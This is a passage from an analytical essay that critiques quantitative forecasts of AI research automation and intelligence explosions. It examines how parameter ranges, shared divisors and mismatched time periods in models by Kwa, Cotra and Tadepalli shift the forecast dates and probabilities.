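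Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. A wall, as he uses the term, includes companies finding no new way to benefit from extra resources. In his model that would be a return close to zero, which his range excludes. The forecast therefore assumes no wall, and a reader who thinks one is plausible would need to add that probability separately.

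An older forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), placed uncertainty on the compute needed instead of on the capability gained per doubling. It used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system. Its central estimates under one family of hypotheses ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, a gap of 23 doublings. If compute grows steadily, each extra doubling adds the same amount of time, so this range doesn't produce the skew that comes from dividing by an uncertain gain per doubling.

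The growth rates still matter in Cotra's model. Her best guess gave a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be attainable by 2050, but the same model gave 35% by 2070 when Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute entered growth and price forecasts from a group of experienced forecasters.

### Software growth and v

Kwa calls the measurement of algorithmic progress one of the two main uncertainties in timelines, but his parameter list sets that progress at a single value, 5× a year. Using 3× or 10×, both published estimates, changes the wait at the midpoint to 7.1 or 4.5 years.

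Whether a simulation should include that range depends on how v is estimated. If v is estimated from how fast automation has risen, overestimating the growth of effective compute lowers v by the same factor, and the two errors cancel, as they did for the return.

In his exchange with Lifland, Kwa paired a 2.4-fold yearly rise in the odds of automation with 45× yearly growth in effective compute, which implies a 1/v of 4.3, just outside the range in his model. With the model's 13× growth, the same rise in odds implies a 1/v of 2.9, close to the midpoint. Each 1/v gives a wait of 5.8 years with its own growth rate. Swapping the growth rates changes the wait to 8.7 years for a 1/v of 4.3 and 3.9 years for a 1/v of 2.9.

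If v comes from an observed rise in automation, a simulation that draws it independently of software growth will produce many such mismatched pairs, and its range will be too wide. Keeping software growth fixed avoids the mismatch. But if v comes from another source, such as a guess about which tasks are hard, its error doesn't offset the error in software growth, and fixing software growth makes the range too narrow. We can't tell which case applies when the values are collected from other models and conversations.

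The present level of automation and v are also related, and errors in the two reinforce each other. When they are drawn independently, raising the starting share from 25% to 50% shortens the wait only from 6.3 to 5.1 years. But v could instead be estimated from the rise in the share between January 2025 and January 2026, assuming it started at 20%. If the share has reached 50%, automation is rising fast and the wait is 3.3 years. If it has reached only 25%, the wait is about 20 years. The 20-year wait is the slow extreme, because 20% was Kwa's upper limit for 2025, but it is far outside anything in his simulation.

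Fitting v to several years of data would help, but Kwa doubts that anyone can test the model on the years before 2026, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

### Tadepalli's two ratios

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress sustains itself and doesn't forecast a date. He calls progress that sustains itself without extra compute or human researchers a software-driven intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues excluded this process from their forecast, and it would break the assumption of a constant capability doubling time behind most of the forecasts so far.

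In his model, AI can feed back into AI research in two ways. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough, which Tadepalli expresses as two ratios that must both exceed 1:

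$$r_E = \frac{g_E}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_H}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here g_E is the yearly growth of efficiency and g_R that of research staff. An efficiency ratio above 1 means that each doubling of research effort more than doubles AI labour, which is enough to supply the next doubling. In the capability ratio, g_H is the growth of the time horizon and s is the share of that growth due to better software. k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks, and σ measures how easily extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another.

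Like the return per compute doubling, both ratios divide the growth of an output by the growth of an input. But Tadepalli only checks whether each ratio is above 1. A draw with a very small divisor gives a huge ratio but still counts as one pass, so the heavy tail that can distort an average date does not distort the number of passes.

| Input (growth rates in log points a year) | Baseline | Range | Share of the uncertainty removed by learning this input alone |
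|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 45% |
| Research staff growth | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 11% |
| Task-length index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 2% |
| Software share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1% |
| Horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0% |

The baseline values give an efficiency ratio of 1.07 and a capability ratio of 3.45. Tadepalli drew all six inputs 200,000 times. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns against treating that 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence.

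The median capability ratio across the draws was 2.01, compared with a baseline of 3.45. Most of the gap comes from ranges that are not centred on their baselines. The middle of the range for σ is 0.415, below its baseline of 0.61, which lowers the ratio by a third. The middle of the range for k lowers it by another quarter. As with v and 1/v, the central answer depends on how the modeller lays out the range.

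The model also omits the compute that companies use for training and experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion, so it describes what AI labour could do if experiments were not a bottleneck.

### Two ratios with the same divisor

Research staff growth is the denominator of both ratios, so an error in it changes both by the same factor. If staff grew 1.15 log points a year, the baseline ratios would be 0.80 and 2.58, and the efficiency test would fail. At 0.64, they would be 1.44 and 4.64. Tadepalli accounts for this by using the same draw of staff growth in both ratios.

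The covariance of the two ratios' logarithms equals the variance of their shared divisor's logarithm, provided the other inputs are independent. Tadepalli's range for staff growth implies a log error of 0.17, so the covariance is about 0.03. The ratios have log errors of about 0.43 and 0.68, so their correlation is only about 0.1.

The published results fit this. The efficiency ratio exceeded 1 in 56% of draws and the capability ratio in 85%. If the two ratios were independent, both would exceed 1 in about 48% of draws, close to the 49% Tadepalli found. A shared divisor has a much larger effect when it is the least certain input.

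The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of draws, which suggests that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. A mistake about staff growth can't change which ratio is lower, because staff growth cancels when one is divided by the other. Tadepalli considers this result more robust than the 49%.

A shared divisor cancels in that comparison, but a ratio can be wrong if its numerator and divisor are measured over different periods. Tadepalli measured staff growth largely since late 2022 and inference efficiency from April 2024 to November 2025. If staff grew faster or slower between those later dates than over the full period since late 2022, the efficiency ratio is wrong even if both figures are accurate.

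### Attributing the uncertainty to inputs

The last column of the table gives first-order Sobol indices. Each index is the share of the outcome's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of one input while the others stayed uncertain.

The outcome here is 1 for an explosion and 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of draws with an explosion. At 49%, the variance is about 0.25, close to its maximum. If learning an input's value would show that p is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances, the remaining variance would be 0.09 in either case. That is 36% of 0.25, so the index would be 64%.

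Efficiency growth has an index of 45% because its range extends far beyond that of staff growth, its divisor. In about 18% of draws, efficiency growth is below 0.64, the lowest value for staff growth, so the efficiency test must fail. In about 29%, it is above 1.15, the highest value for staff growth, so the test must pass. Tadepalli found no explosions among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

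The six indices add up to only 61%. Learning the five inputs other than efficiency growth together would remove 24%, more than the 16% that their separate indices add up to. Removing the remaining 31% requires learning efficiency growth and the other inputs together. For example, when efficiency growth is near the threshold, knowing it is little use without knowing how fast staff are growing.

A Sobol index depends on the ranges that the modeller chose, so a low index doesn't show that an input is unimportant. Horizon growth has an index of zero because Tadepalli used METR's trend since 2023, which has a narrow interval. The trend since 2019 corresponds to growth of 1.29 log points a year and the trend since 2024 to 2.84, both outside his range.

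The range for efficiency growth has a similar problem. Tadepalli combined four estimates, of 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 log points a year, giving half the weight to the first. He averaged the estimates and their error bars but did not add the disagreement among the estimates, so the lowest one is far below his range. Drawing from the four sources separately, with the same weights, would widen the interval for the efficiency ratio to roughly 0.07 to 3.1. The ratio would still exceed 1 in about 57% of draws, so the 49% would hardly change.

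### Where the software share comes from

Tadepalli justifies the independent draws by saying that the inputs come from "unrelated data sources". His appendix shows that this is not true of the software share and horizon growth. He calculates the share as

$$s = \frac{1.27}{1.27 + \ln 4.5} = 0.46$$

The 1.27 is the yearly algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues inferred from the growth of METR's time horizon, using their return of 0.454, and 4.5× is the yearly growth of training compute. Substituting their formula for the 1.27 gives

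$$s = 1 - \frac{0.454 \times \ln 4.5}{\text{horizon growth}}$$

So the software share was derived from horizon growth, and faster growth means a higher share. The product of the two is therefore slightly more uncertain than it would be if they were drawn independently. On the long-run trend, its log error is about 0.31 instead of 0.28, and k and σ contribute much more to the error in the capability ratio.

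The larger problem is that the two numbers describe different periods. A share of 0.46 goes with horizon growth of 1.26 log points a year, which means a doubling about every 200 days. Tadepalli multiplies it by growth of 1.93, the trend since 2023. There are two ways to make the pair consistent:

| Horizon growth used for both | Software share | Capability ratio at baseline | Draws with an explosion |
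|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as published | 0.46 | 3.45 | 49% |
| Long-run trend, 1.26 | 0.46 | 2.2 | about 38% |
| Trend since 2023, 1.93 | 0.65 | 4.9 | about 53% |

The last column approximates the capability ratio with a log-normal distribution and shifts its median by the same factor as the baseline. The third row assumes that compute growth and the return stayed the same after 2023. If compute also grew faster in those years, the software share would be lower.

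Tadepalli checked the 0.46 against two other estimates. The capability index of Ho and colleagues attributes 52% of progress to software, and an older estimate of efficiency in pretraining, the first stage of training, gives 40%. Neither relies on METR's tasks, so they support a share of about half. They do not show whether the share has risen as horizon growth has sped up.

### A measured value for Kwa's return

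Kwa suggests estimating v from time horizons and the distribution of task lengths, and Tadepalli's k allows such an estimate. Tadepalli assumes that, for long tasks, each doubling of the time horizon divides the share of work that AI cannot yet do by 2^k. At k = 1.31, each doubling automates 60% of the remaining work.

In Kwa's model, when most of the work is already automated, the remaining share falls by a factor of 2^v with each doubling of effective compute. Each of those doublings lengthens the horizon by 0.454 doublings, if the return of Whitfill and colleagues is right. Therefore

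$$v \approx 0.454 \times k$$

The baseline k gives a v of 0.59 and a 1/v of 1.7, near the fast end of the 1.5 to 4.2 range that Kwa guessed. At constant growth, AI would then reach 99% automation in spring 2029. Tadepalli's full range for k, from 0.52 to 1.87, gives values of 1/v from 4.2 down to 1.2, which is close to Kwa's range.

However, the estimate of k is sensitive to the cut-off for task length. Tadepalli fitted it to the human completion times of the 15 METR tasks longer than four hours. Lowering the cut-off to two hours gives 0.73, and lowering it to one hour gives 0.52. If task lengths followed the curve he assumes, the cut-off would make little difference.

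METR's set also has no measured task longer than 18.5 hours. A shortage of long tasks makes long work look rarer than it is, which raises k and brings the date forward. Changing the cut-off from four hours to one hour moves the date from spring 2029 to spring 2034, the latest that Kwa's range allows at constant growth.
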